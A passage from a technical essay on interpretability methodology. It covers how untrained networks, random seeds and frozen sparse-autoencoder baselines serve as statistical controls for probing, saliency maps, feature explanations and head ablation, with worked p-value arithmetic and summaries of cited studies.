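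Selectivity also depends on more than the probe. When Hewitt and Liang moved the same linear probe from ELMo's first layer to its second, its accuracy on the random labels fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. The difference must come from how easily the probe could identify words in each layer, which complicates their description of control tasks as learnable only by the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the same problem. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite.

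Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that random labels do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its label in the control task never changes, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's label. The objection matters less if memorising words is the shortcut the researcher is worried about.

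More recent work designs the control task around a different shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control task therefore gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among them. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

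### The best of 144 heads

Interpretability researchers usually score every head and report the best, rather than testing a single head chosen in advance. Suppose that each of the 144 heads in an untrained GPT-2 small has an independent 1% chance of passing some threshold. The chance that none passes is 0.99^144, or about 0.24, so about 76% of untrained networks would contain at least one head that passes. In a model with 1,024 heads, at least one would almost certainly pass.

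One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 144 heads would then need a p-value of at most 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. If each head is compared only with the head in the same position in each control network, reaching a p-value that low requires at least 2,879 control networks.

Comparing the trained network's highest-scoring head with the highest-scoring head from each control takes much less computation. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging paper, explains that this works because a set of tests contains a false positive exactly when its highest score crosses the threshold. The researcher therefore searches each control network in the same way as the trained one and keeps only its highest score. These maxima form the null distribution. Nineteen controls are enough to hold the chance of any false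 positive at 5%, however many heads each network has. Because each control is searched as a whole, the method also accounts for dependence between heads in the same network.

For example, suppose the prefix-matching scores of untrained heads follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.005. Fewer than one untrained head in 200 would score 0.033 or higher, so a trained head with that score looks unusual. But the best of 144 untrained heads would typically score about 0.033, so that score would be ordinary for the best head in a trained network of the same size.

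The search has to be the same in every respect for the trained network and the controls. If the researcher tried three sets of prompts on the trained network and reported the best result, each control's score should also be its best result across those three sets.

Controlling the chance of even one false positive can discard real findings, as Bennett and colleagues acknowledge. The alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. This suits a catalogue of thousands of SAE features, where a few mistakes do little harm. A claim that a particular model contains an induction head usually depends on one or two heads, so the stricter standard suits it better.

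Selecting the highest-scoring of many heads also inflates its score, because that head probably benefited from luck. Researchers can correct this by choosing heads on one set of examples and measuring them on another. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) did this with 144 heads. The five heads chosen on the first set had a larger effect on the second set than any of the 1,000 control draws in each of two comparisons, giving p = 0.001. The evidence that the effect was specific to the target task was much weaker, with p = 0.078 in the main run and 0.274 in a larger repeat. The controls were other heads in the same trained model, so a low p-value shows that the chosen heads matter more than other heads, but not that training produced them.

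Correcting for multiple experiments also raises the number of controls a study needs. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared sets of heads with 20 random sets in 12 settings. The Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni's, requires the smallest of 12 p-values to be at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. With 20 controls, no p-value can be lower than 0.048, so no result could have passed, however strong the effect. The study needed at least 239 controls. It later drew 250 for two of the settings, which lowers the minimum p-value to 0.004.

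### What one control seed supports

Many papers still use a single untrained control. Two from 2026 show how much the strength of such evidence can vary.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, look for concepts in individual dimensions of the residual stream, using only the sign of each value. For a concept such as animals, they compare how often a dimension is positive for tokens in the concept and for the rest of the vocabulary. A score of 0.5 means no difference and 1 means perfect separation. They count a concept as discoverable at 0.75, a gap of 50 percentage points between the two rates. They ran the same procedure on one randomly initialised copy of each of three models.

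| Model | Untrained score | Trained score | Concepts discoverable in the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

Here too, searching through many dimensions raises the score that chance can produce. If each of 2,560 dimensions took random signs on 50 tokens, the best one would typically have the same sign on about 38 tokens and score about 0.63. The untrained scores for Qwen and Gemma are no higher.

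The 11 concepts in untrained Mistral are harder to explain. Nalagatla and colleagues attribute the untrained models' scores to similarity between input embeddings, which they say is stronger with Mistral's smaller vocabulary. But if the control's embeddings were also random, as their description implies, two animal words would have embeddings no more alike than any other two words. Some concepts may instead have had fewer usable tokens, since a smaller vocabulary contains fewer whole words. With only ten tokens, about eight of Mistral's 4,096 dimensions would have the same sign on all ten by chance, which is enough for a score of 0.75. Running more seeds would help to settle this, because different concepts should pass each time if chance is responsible.

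*The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Ding, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. Researchers often take similarity between a model's image and text activations as a sign that it combines the two. When Wang and colleagues replaced the image tokens with random noise, accuracy fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, but the similarity stayed high. They measured similarity by taking the 30 main directions of variation in each set of activations and finding the closest match between the two spaces those directions span. A score of 1 means that the spaces share a direction. To test whether the architecture alone produces high similarity under noise, they redrew the weights of four models at random.

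| Model | Untrained similarity | Trained similarity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 0.736 | 0.987 | 0.251 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 0.615 | 0.963 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.681 | 0.902 | 0.221 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.669 | 0.745 | 0.076 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the high similarity comes from the trained weights and is not a general property of the architecture. The first three rows are fairly good evidence that training raised the similarity, but the last row is not. The paper does not report how much similarity varies over repeated redraws. A difference of 0.076 would be convincing if the standard deviation between seeds were 0.01, but unremarkable if it were 0.05.

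The architecture also contributes more than their conclusion suggests. In the 7B Qwen model, which has a width of 3,584, two unrelated 30-dimensional spaces would have a similarity of only about 0.18. The untrained network reached 0.669, so most of the similarity in the last row arises without training.

With a single control, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/2. Testing 175 concepts doesn't change this, because they all share the same random draw. Using several models helps a little. If training made no difference, the trained version would score higher than its control in all four of Wang and colleagues' models with probability 1/16, or about 0.06.

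One control can still be good evidence if researchers have other reasons to think that the scores hardly vary, but assuming this is risky. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compared removing selected heads with removing randomly chosen ones, at first using one random set per model, and later added eight more. In OLMo 1B, the results had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points, so the original set was representative. In Pythia 1B, the original set had given 36.05%, the highest of all nine, while the other eight averaged 8%. The paper recommends at least five seeds when an effect is large or goes in an unexpected direction. Its controls were random choices of heads in trained models, but the same caution applies to random weights.

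### A null hypothesis that nobody believes

A sceptic could object that the test is pointless because a language model's ability to write a paragraph already shows that its weights aren't random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls correcting these artefacts "a very low bar".

The hypothesis under test, however, is only that this score is no higher than random networks would give, which can be true even of a network that training has changed completely. Zhang and Wu's trained vision network, for example, had learned to recognise objects but had fewer number-selective units than the untrained one.

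The objection is stronger when the trained network passes the test. If the control scores barely vary, even a trivial difference, such as a slight effect of larger weights, will be statistically significant. A low p-value therefore adds little evidence that the component was learned unless the difference is large and remains with controls that retain more of the trained network.

A low p-value also applies to only one trained network. Adding more untrained controls can't show that training would usually produce the component, because another training run might not. Researchers who want to make that general claim need several trained networks. With five trained and five untrained networks, there are 252 ways to label five of the ten as trained. If all five trained networks score higher than all five untrained ones, the p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. This test needs far fewer untrained networks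 than the 100 used for the probing experiments, but training four extra models takes much more compute than drawing random weights.

### When the trained network does not stand out

The p-value in the sentiment experiment is the chance that the trained score would rank at least this high if the null hypothesis were true. A high p-value therefore means only that the trained score would not be unusual for a random network. It can't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

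Suppose a probe reaches 74% on a trained network, while 100 untrained controls average 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points. About nine controls will score at least 74%, giving a p-value of about 0.10. The best estimate is still that the trained network scores four points higher than a typical untrained one. If the trained network's own step-0 checkpoint scored 67%, accuracy rose by seven points during training. The comparison with new seeds did not detect this rise because it was comparable to the ordinary variation between random networks. To claim that training had no effect, researchers need to show that the plausible range for the difference excludes any effect large enough to matter.

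With ten controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the test will fail at the 0.05 threshold regardless of what the network has learned.

A task can also be so easy for untrained controls that training has little room to improve the score. Individual words reveal a lot about whether a film review is positive, and random layers preserve information about those words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests adding a task whose answer a linear probe cannot read from the tokens. For instance, "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, so averaging their embeddings cannot separate them. Untrained controls should do much worse on such pairs, which would make it easier to detect anything BERT had learned about combining words. Giving the probe fewer training examples may also help. Hewitt and Liang cite a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman in which this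 was effective for distinguishing trained networks from random ones.

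## What follows when the untrained network passes

If a study runs enough controls to measure the difference precisely, and its untrained networks score about as high as the trained one, the score is not evidence that training produced the component. The reason the untrained networks scored so well then determines what the researcher can still say about the trained network.

An untrained network may pass because the analysis ignores the weights and supplies the structure itself. An edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a photograph, would "explain" every image classifier equally well. A sufficiently flexible alignment map, a function fitted to match activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm, can also succeed on a random network. We can't learn anything about the trained network from such an analysis either.

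The structure may come from the input or the architecture rather than from training. For example, each token's embedding is still present many layers later, so an analysis can find it there in any transformer, trained or not. Such a finding is true of the trained network but isn't a result of training.

The random network may also really compute something simple. Saxe and colleagues' random filters, for instance, were selective for frequency, unlike a single pixel. In that case, the component exists in both the trained and untrained networks, and the researcher has to ask whether training strengthened it.

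More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Each predicts the result of a different follow-up experiment.

| Why the untrained network scored well | Follow-up experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis ignores the weights | Change the weights, using inputs on which the networks should behave differently | The output of the analysis hardly changes |
| The structure comes from the input | Remove that structure from the input | The score falls to chance |
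| The random network computes something simple | Run the analysis on the network's input as well as on its later layers | The score is higher in the later layers |

### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map shows how much each pixel of an image mattered to a classifier's output. Many methods produce such maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing whether the maps depend on the classifier's weights at all, rather than relying on whether they look sensible.

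"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" started with a trained classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers, beginning at the output and working down until no trained weights remained. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. After each step, the paper computed a new saliency map for the same image and measured how similar it was to the original map. It also randomised single layers while the others kept their trained weights, with similar results. A saliency method fails this test if its map for the random network looks like its map for the trained one.

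| Method | How it produces a map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how the class score responds to a small change in each pixel | The map changed |
| GradCAM | Weights the responses of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients | The map changed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | The signs changed but the outline remained |
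| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the pixel values | The signs changed but the outline remained |
| Guided Backpropagation | Computes gradients but discards negative values at every ReLU | The map hardly changed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map | The map hardly changed |

Even these results depend on the similarity measure. By SSIM, a common measure of how alike two images look, the GradCAM maps for Inception stayed about as similar to the originals as the Guided Backpropagation maps did.

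The mixed results in the middle of the table come from multiplying the gradient by the input. Suppose 80 of an image's 100 pixels are black (zero) and the other 20 are equally bright. The product is then zero at every black pixel, whatever the gradient. If two networks have unrelated gradients, ranking the pixels by the absolute size of the product still gives a rank correlation of about 0.98, because the same 80 pixels are at the bottom of both rankings. With the signs kept, the correlation is zero on average. A researcher would therefore conclude that the method is insensitive to the weights if they ignored the signs, and sensitive if they kept them.

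Guided Backpropagation produced maps much like those of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues showed how a network can produce such outlines without training. In a network with one small filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. Inside a uniform region, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the map is flat. At an edge the pattern is different, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random. They concluded that methods that fail the test can't help debug a model.

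Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images could explain the failures. An MNIST image contains only a handwritten digit, so a correct map of the trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may respond to it too. The two maps could then look alike even if the method were perfectly sensitive to the weights. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have a milder version of this problem.

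Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the trained and random networks' maps ought to differ. In one, every picture combined two ImageNet photographs from different groups of classes, and the network had to name the object from the first group. If the picture contained an espresso and a baboon, the right answer was "espresso". In their example maps, Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network, but only the relevant one for the trained network. They judged these maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. Still, a method that ignored the weights could not have picked out the object that determined the label. So Guided Backpropagation does depend on the weights, and at least part of its apparent failure came from the images used to test it.

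A method can also pass the randomization test because its maps are noisy. Binder, Weber and colleagues pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023) that two maps of unrelated noise have almost no similarity, so a method that returned random pixels would score very well. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives gradient maps an advantage in the test.

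Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation results with a test that uses only the trained network. They took the regions a map marked as most important, replaced them with blurred patches, and measured how fast the classifier's score for the image dropped. On three ImageNet classifiers, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, all of which had beaten it in the randomisation test. The blurring test measures something about the trained network, which is the one people use, but it isn't a perfect standard either, because blurred patches make images unnatural.

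They also argued that a faithful map should barely change when randomising a layer barely changes the network's output. When they randomised one convolutional layer near the output of a ResNet, the logits for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones, because the residual connection carried most of the signal around that layer. In networks without residual connections, the strongest activations in the lower, still-trained layers tend to contribute the most to the random layers that follow. Suppose that one group of activations is five times as large as another group with the same number of members, and that its total contribution to a randomly weighted neuron is positive. By their theorem, the smaller activations will contribute more than the larger ones only about 6% of the time.

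Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomising the weights affects a method's maps, but cannot rank the methods that pass. Among other repairs, they suggest leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through residual connections.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) developed two revised tests in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One randomises the network from the input upwards and averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. Gradient methods did worse on this test, as expected if noise had been helping them. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so the noise that averaging can remove explains only a small part of the differences.

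Their other test uses the entropy of a map's pixel values to measure how much more disordered the map becomes once all the weights are random. None of the ten methods they tried was consistently the best. The test assumes that a faithful map of a random network looks disordered. This is doubtful because random convolutional filters respond to edges, so a faithful map of them might well show edges.

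These critics object to how the original test measures whether an explanation depends on the network's weights, but none disputes that it should. Their proposed fixes have not replaced the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, still randomises from the output down and reports absolute rank correlations. Given the objections, the test is useful only as a yes-or-no check, and only on images for which the trained and random networks should produce different maps.

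### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The same question arose for SAEs several years later. An SAE's encoder multiplies an activation vector by a matrix and, in a common version, keeps only the few largest results. Each result is the activation of one feature. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by that feature's activation and adds up the products. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to bring this sum as close as possible to the original vector.

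Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE kept 32 features active at a time and had 64 times as many features as the residual stream had dimensions, or 262,144 for the largest model. That is too many features for people to read through, so researchers usually have a language model describe and score them.

To score a feature, a language model (Llama 3.1 70B in this study) first reads passages that strongly activate the feature and writes an explanation of what they have in common. It then sees passages with certain tokens marked, which activate the feature in some passages but not in others. Using only the explanation, the model judges which marks are correct. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives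 1. Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE.

The comparison covered the trained network, three random versions of it, and a version with trained weights but meaningless input. The results, summarised in the table, varied somewhat with model size and layer.

| Network | Explanation scores | Range of tokens that activate a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Wider in later layers |
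| Step-0 checkpoint | Similar to trained in many settings | Narrow |
| Norm-matched control | Similar to trained in many settings | Narrow |
| Norm-matched control with trained embeddings | Similar to trained in many settings | Narrow |
| Trained weights, with a fresh random vector for every token | Near chance | Wide in every layer |

The last row rules out the simplest explanation, that an SAE and a language model will find convincing features in anything. Unlike the version in that row, the random versions always give the same token the same embedding. That consistency is enough for good scores, even when the embeddings are random.

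The example features detect a token regardless of its meaning. One feature in layer 12 of the step-0 checkpoint was active on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics running shoes. Its explanation began "Nouns denoting people who train others", which is wrong for two of the three passages but would still help a judge pick out the right word. A norm-matched control had a feature for "Stark", which was active on Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark.

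The quality of the SAE also seems to have little effect on the explanation score. On Pythia 1B, Heap and colleagues tried much smaller SAEs, with twice as many features as dimensions and four features active at a time. These reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but their scores were similar.

### Why norm-matched controls came closer

On several measures, the norm-matched controls were closer to the trained network than the step-0 checkpoint was. The difference was clearest in the larger models for the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of a feature vector's entries. Heap and colleagues suggest the size of the weights as the explanation, because it affects how fast activations grow from layer to layer.

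This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. It would make the closer match less interesting, because the L1 norm rises when activations get larger. Two networks can therefore agree on it because their activations have similar sizes, whatever features they contain. One could test this by multiplying the step-0 weights in each layer by a constant so that their size matches that of the trained weights. If the step-0 results then moved to the level of the norm-matched ones, size alone would account for the difference.

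### Counting the tokens behind a feature

Heap and colleagues expected trained networks to have more abstract features than random ones, so they looked for a measure that would reveal this. For each feature, they took the passages that activated it most and added up its activation on each distinct token. Dividing by the total gives each token's share *p*, and the token entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*.

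A feature that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of zero. A feature whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks. It was generally lower in the random networks and did not rise in this way, so their later layers still had mostly single-token features. This is the clearest difference between trained and random networks in the study, and the explanation scores did not show it.

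High entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. It was highest with the fresh random vectors, where features were active on many unrelated tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore also plotted entropy against explanation score for individual features of the largest model. In the random networks, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its explanation worked. Of the networks they tested, only the trained one had features that responded to many tokens and still had good explanations. Such a feature might respond to many different words about economic growth.

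Token entropy can miss things a network has learned. A feature that is active on "bank" only when it means a financial institution would have zero entropy, even though the network has to use context to distinguish that meaning from others. A feature for "river", "River" and "rivers" would have higher entropy but be much less impressive. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary and say it does not measure abstractness directly.

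### Sparse inputs and random layers

Heap and colleagues considered two ways a random network's activations could have the sparse structure that SAEs are designed to find. The network could preserve sparse structure already in its input, or it could create sparse structure itself.

Multiplying by a single random matrix preserves the sparse structure of an input. Suppose an input vector is *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the possible directions and only a few entries of *z* are not zero. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The same few entries of *z* are active, but the directions are now the columns of *WD* instead of the columns of *D*. An SAE can search for these new directions just as it would for the old ones.

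One experiment tested a nonlinear network, a random two-layer MLP, on artificial data built from 512 directions in a 256-dimensional space, with about five directions active at a time. SAEs were trained on both the MLP's input and its output. For comparison, the experiment was repeated with Gaussian noise of matching mean and spread but no sparse structure.

Before the MLP, the SAEs needed far fewer active features to reconstruct the sparse data as accurately as the noise. After the MLP, the difference was much smaller, and the outputs were fairly sparse for both inputs. Heap and colleagues then tried GloVe word vectors, which a separate program had learned from text. These were easier for an SAE to reconstruct sparsely than matching noise, though the gap was smaller than for the artificial data. A random MLP made both the word vectors and the noise easier to reconstruct sparsely.

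Both mechanisms can occur, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in the Pythia models. If the networks merely preserve the structure of their inputs, the features come from the tokens. If random layers make activations sparser, the untrained network does compute something, but it is a general change in the shape of the data, not a particular concept. The single-token features in the random Pythia models suggest that token identity accounts for most of the explanation scores. One could check this by training SAEs directly on the random embeddings and comparing their scores with those from later layers.

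### When random models did worse

Trained networks have done clearly better than random ones in other SAE studies. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that a trained one-layer transformer had higher explanation scores than a random one. Heap and colleagues see no contradiction, because their random models also scored relatively poorly at the smallest size. The gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew.

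One possible reason is dictionary size. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, but the SAEs for the 70-million-parameter model had only 32,768 features, too few to give every token its own. The SAEs for the largest model had about five features for every token in the vocabulary. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the small SAEs on Pythia 1B had only 4,096 features and still scored well.

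Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on models that play chess and found considerably more meaningful structure in the trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that language favours random networks more than chess does. A concept such as "serendipitous" appears rarely in text and has its own word, so a feature for the word looks like a feature for the concept. A useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or have a token of its own.

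The chess result also suggests a better kind of test. A chess model reads a list of moves, and whether a knight is on a particular square depends on many of them. A random network preserves information about the moves but hasn't been trained to compute the position of the pieces. An SAE feature that tracks the position is therefore much better evidence of learning than one that a language model can easily describe. The sentiment experiments in BERT had a similar weakness, because sentiment was largely predictable from individual words.

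Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average explanation score doesn't show that an SAE has found learned computation. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing that training produced. They tested one family of models, one text dataset and one model for writing explanations. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The title used at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, is about the metrics instead and describes the evidence better.

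### Randomising the tool instead of the network

A good SAE score may depend on what the network learned, what the SAE learned, or both. Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the SAE as usual. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead used trained language models and prevented parts of the SAE from learning.

They built three restricted SAEs. In the first, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In the second, the encoder was random and frozen, so each feature responded to a random direction in the activations, and only the features' thresholds and the decoder could learn. In the third, which they call "soft-frozen", the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

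The table gives average scores over three seeds for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE had 73,728 features, of which about 160 were active at a time. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, with 1 being perfect. The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that recognises a concept, such as the language of a text, from the SAE's one or five most relevant features, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

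| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On explanations, a language model's accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one, where guessing would give 0.5.

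Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, which is fair for some metrics. Using one feature, the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the fully trained SAE's improvement over guessing. They attribute this result partly to the number of features, since some of the 73,728 will correlate with any given concept by chance. The same problem arises when picking the best of many attention heads.

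But no single baseline matched the fully trained SAE on everything. The headline comparison uses the best baseline for each metric, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing. Across all the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one feature, and 20 of 30 on editing. There were only three seeds per SAE, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the scores were equal. The frozen encoder also did much worse on explanations, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

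The soft-frozen SAE, which came closest overall, is less random than it sounds. Its decoder directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values, but a direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to its starting value. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to a given feature, so the decoder can learn a great deal within the limit. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that there is practically no chance that any decoder direction can come within 0.8 of an arbitrary feature, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough for the tests they used. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.691, probing to 0.637 and editing to 0.681.

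The two fully frozen baselines are therefore the better controls, although each has one part that learns. The frozen decoder's directions also contain some information about the network, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them with the same covariance as its activations. When they drew the directions uniformly at random instead, explained variance was only 0.430, while the probing score was 0.669.

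A more direct problem for SAEs is that they can reconstruct data well while finding almost none of its true features. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial data whose true features they knew. They combined 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features. When all directions were equally common, a popular design called BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK, the design that Heap and colleagues used, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real networks, TopK found 43% and the other three designs found between 7% and 9%, mostly the most common directions.

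Unlike the experiments on random transformers, these test the effect of training the SAE rather than the language model. Gemma is already trained, so even a random direction in its activations can respond to a concept it learned. An interpretable feature in a frozen SAE may therefore respond to a pattern that Gemma's training produced. The baseline casts doubt on the claim that the SAE has found the particular directions the model uses. A researcher needs a random network as a control to claim that a model learned a concept, and also needs a random SAE to claim that an SAE discovered the model's own features.

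Defenders of SAEs can accept most of this. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against the method. If a new SAE design clearly beat all three baselines, they would count that as stronger evidence that it had learned real features. They also discuss the objection that SAE features may be meaningful as groups even if single features are not. They reply that researchers label and manipulate features one at a time, so a defence based on groups would give up the main reason for using SAEs. However, the probing results give the objection some support, because the fully trained SAE's lead over the best baseline in the table grew from 0.029 with one feature to 0.052 with five.

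## Causal evidence and what it shows in untrained networks

Researchers often answer doubts about descriptive scores with interventions such as ablation, which test whether the network uses a component but not whether training produced it. An untrained network is hard to use as a control for these interventions because some cannot succeed there, whatever the network contains, and others are almost certain to.

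### Ablation, patching and circuit discovery

Researchers can ablate a component by replacing its output with zeros (zero ablation), with an average over many prompts (mean ablation), or with its output on another prompt (resampling). *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B lowered accuracy on an induction test from 4.05% to zero, although none of the eight was an induction head. This would be expected, because the two kinds of head work together.

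Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a carefully chosen second prompt. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) illustrates it with a sentence about a war that lasted from 1973 to "19", which the model should complete with a number above 73. The researcher first runs the model on the same sentence with 1901 as the starting year and saves the activations, then runs it on the original sentence while replacing one head's output with the saved value. If the model now gives more probability to years before 1973, that head was carrying information about the starting year.

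Circuit discovery extends causal testing to the whole network. It treats attention heads and MLP layers as the nodes of a graph, with an edge wherever one node's output forms part of another's input. A candidate circuit is a subset of the edges. To run it alone, the researcher patches or ablates every other edge. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the resulting output matches that of the full model. Automated methods search for a small circuit with high faithfulness, for instance by going through the edges one at a time and removing each one that barely affects the output.

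### The floor effect

To show that training produced an induction head, a researcher might compare the effect of ablating it with the effect of ablating heads in an untrained control. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses 2,000 prompts in which a random token A is followed by another random token B, and A appears again at the end, so the correct prediction is B. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 would typically get none of the 2,000 right, so no ablation can lower its accuracy. The trained model gets some right, and its accuracy falls when the head is ablated.

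A head can affect task performance in the trained model but not in the untrained one simply because only the trained model can do the task. Any head that the trained model needs for the task would therefore count as learned under this comparison, even if its attention weights never changed, as in the transformers that learned associative recall with only their embeddings trained.

Measuring the correct token's logit instead of accuracy avoids a score of exactly zero but doesn't fix the comparison. Removing a head from an untrained network shifts the logits, but there is no reason to expect the shift to favour or disfavour the correct token on average.

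The floor can also be a problem in trained models. OLMo 1B, another open language model, got 20 of these 2,000 prompts right (1.00%), and removing its induction heads reduced that to one. The effect is clear, but a head that contributed a tenth as much would be almost impossible to detect.

One way to avoid the floor is to measure how well a circuit reproduces the untrained network's own outputs, whether or not they are correct. But some untrained transformers favour the same few tokens on almost any input, which could make even a poor circuit look faithful. For many claims, resetting the head to its initial weights inside the trained network is a better test, because performance there has room to fall. Most studies instead compare the chosen heads with other heads in the same trained model.

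### Random heads and random subnetworks

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* selected heads by how many times an even share of attention they gave to the right token. It then compared removing all the heads above a threshold with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Matching the layers matters because some layers affect the output much more than others. The table gives accuracy on the induction test, in percent, for a threshold of ten times the even share. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token.

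| Model | Intact | Induction heads removed | First random set removed | Eight more random sets: mean | Eight more random sets: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05 | 0 | 36.05 | 8.02 | 0.65 to 28.30 |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.75 to 1.95 |
| OLMoE | 4.80 | 0 | 6.55 | 6.73 | 3.85 to 15.60 |

The first random set from Pythia 1B is the unrepresentative one mentioned earlier. Removing it made the model almost nine times as accurate, and further ablations did not explain why.

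In each of the three models, removing the induction heads did more damage than removing any of the nine random sets, so the formula for control networks gives p = 1/10 for each model. If the induction heads were no more important than random ones, the probability that removing them would do the most damage in all three models would be 1/1,000. This is good evidence that these heads matter more than their neighbours.

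Randomly chosen control heads have to come from the same layers as the heads being tested. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* also trained a small eight-layer model with six seeds to retrieve a code word from earlier in a story. In one seed, removing four first-layer heads lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, while removing four other first-layer heads had no such effect. In a second seed, the selected heads were all in the last two layers, and removing them lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%. Removing the four first-layer heads at the same positions as in the first seed lowered it to 25.1%. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* concludes that both seeds use these four heads. But the random heads tested in the second seed came from the last two layers, so perhaps removing any four first-layer heads would have lowered accuracy as much.

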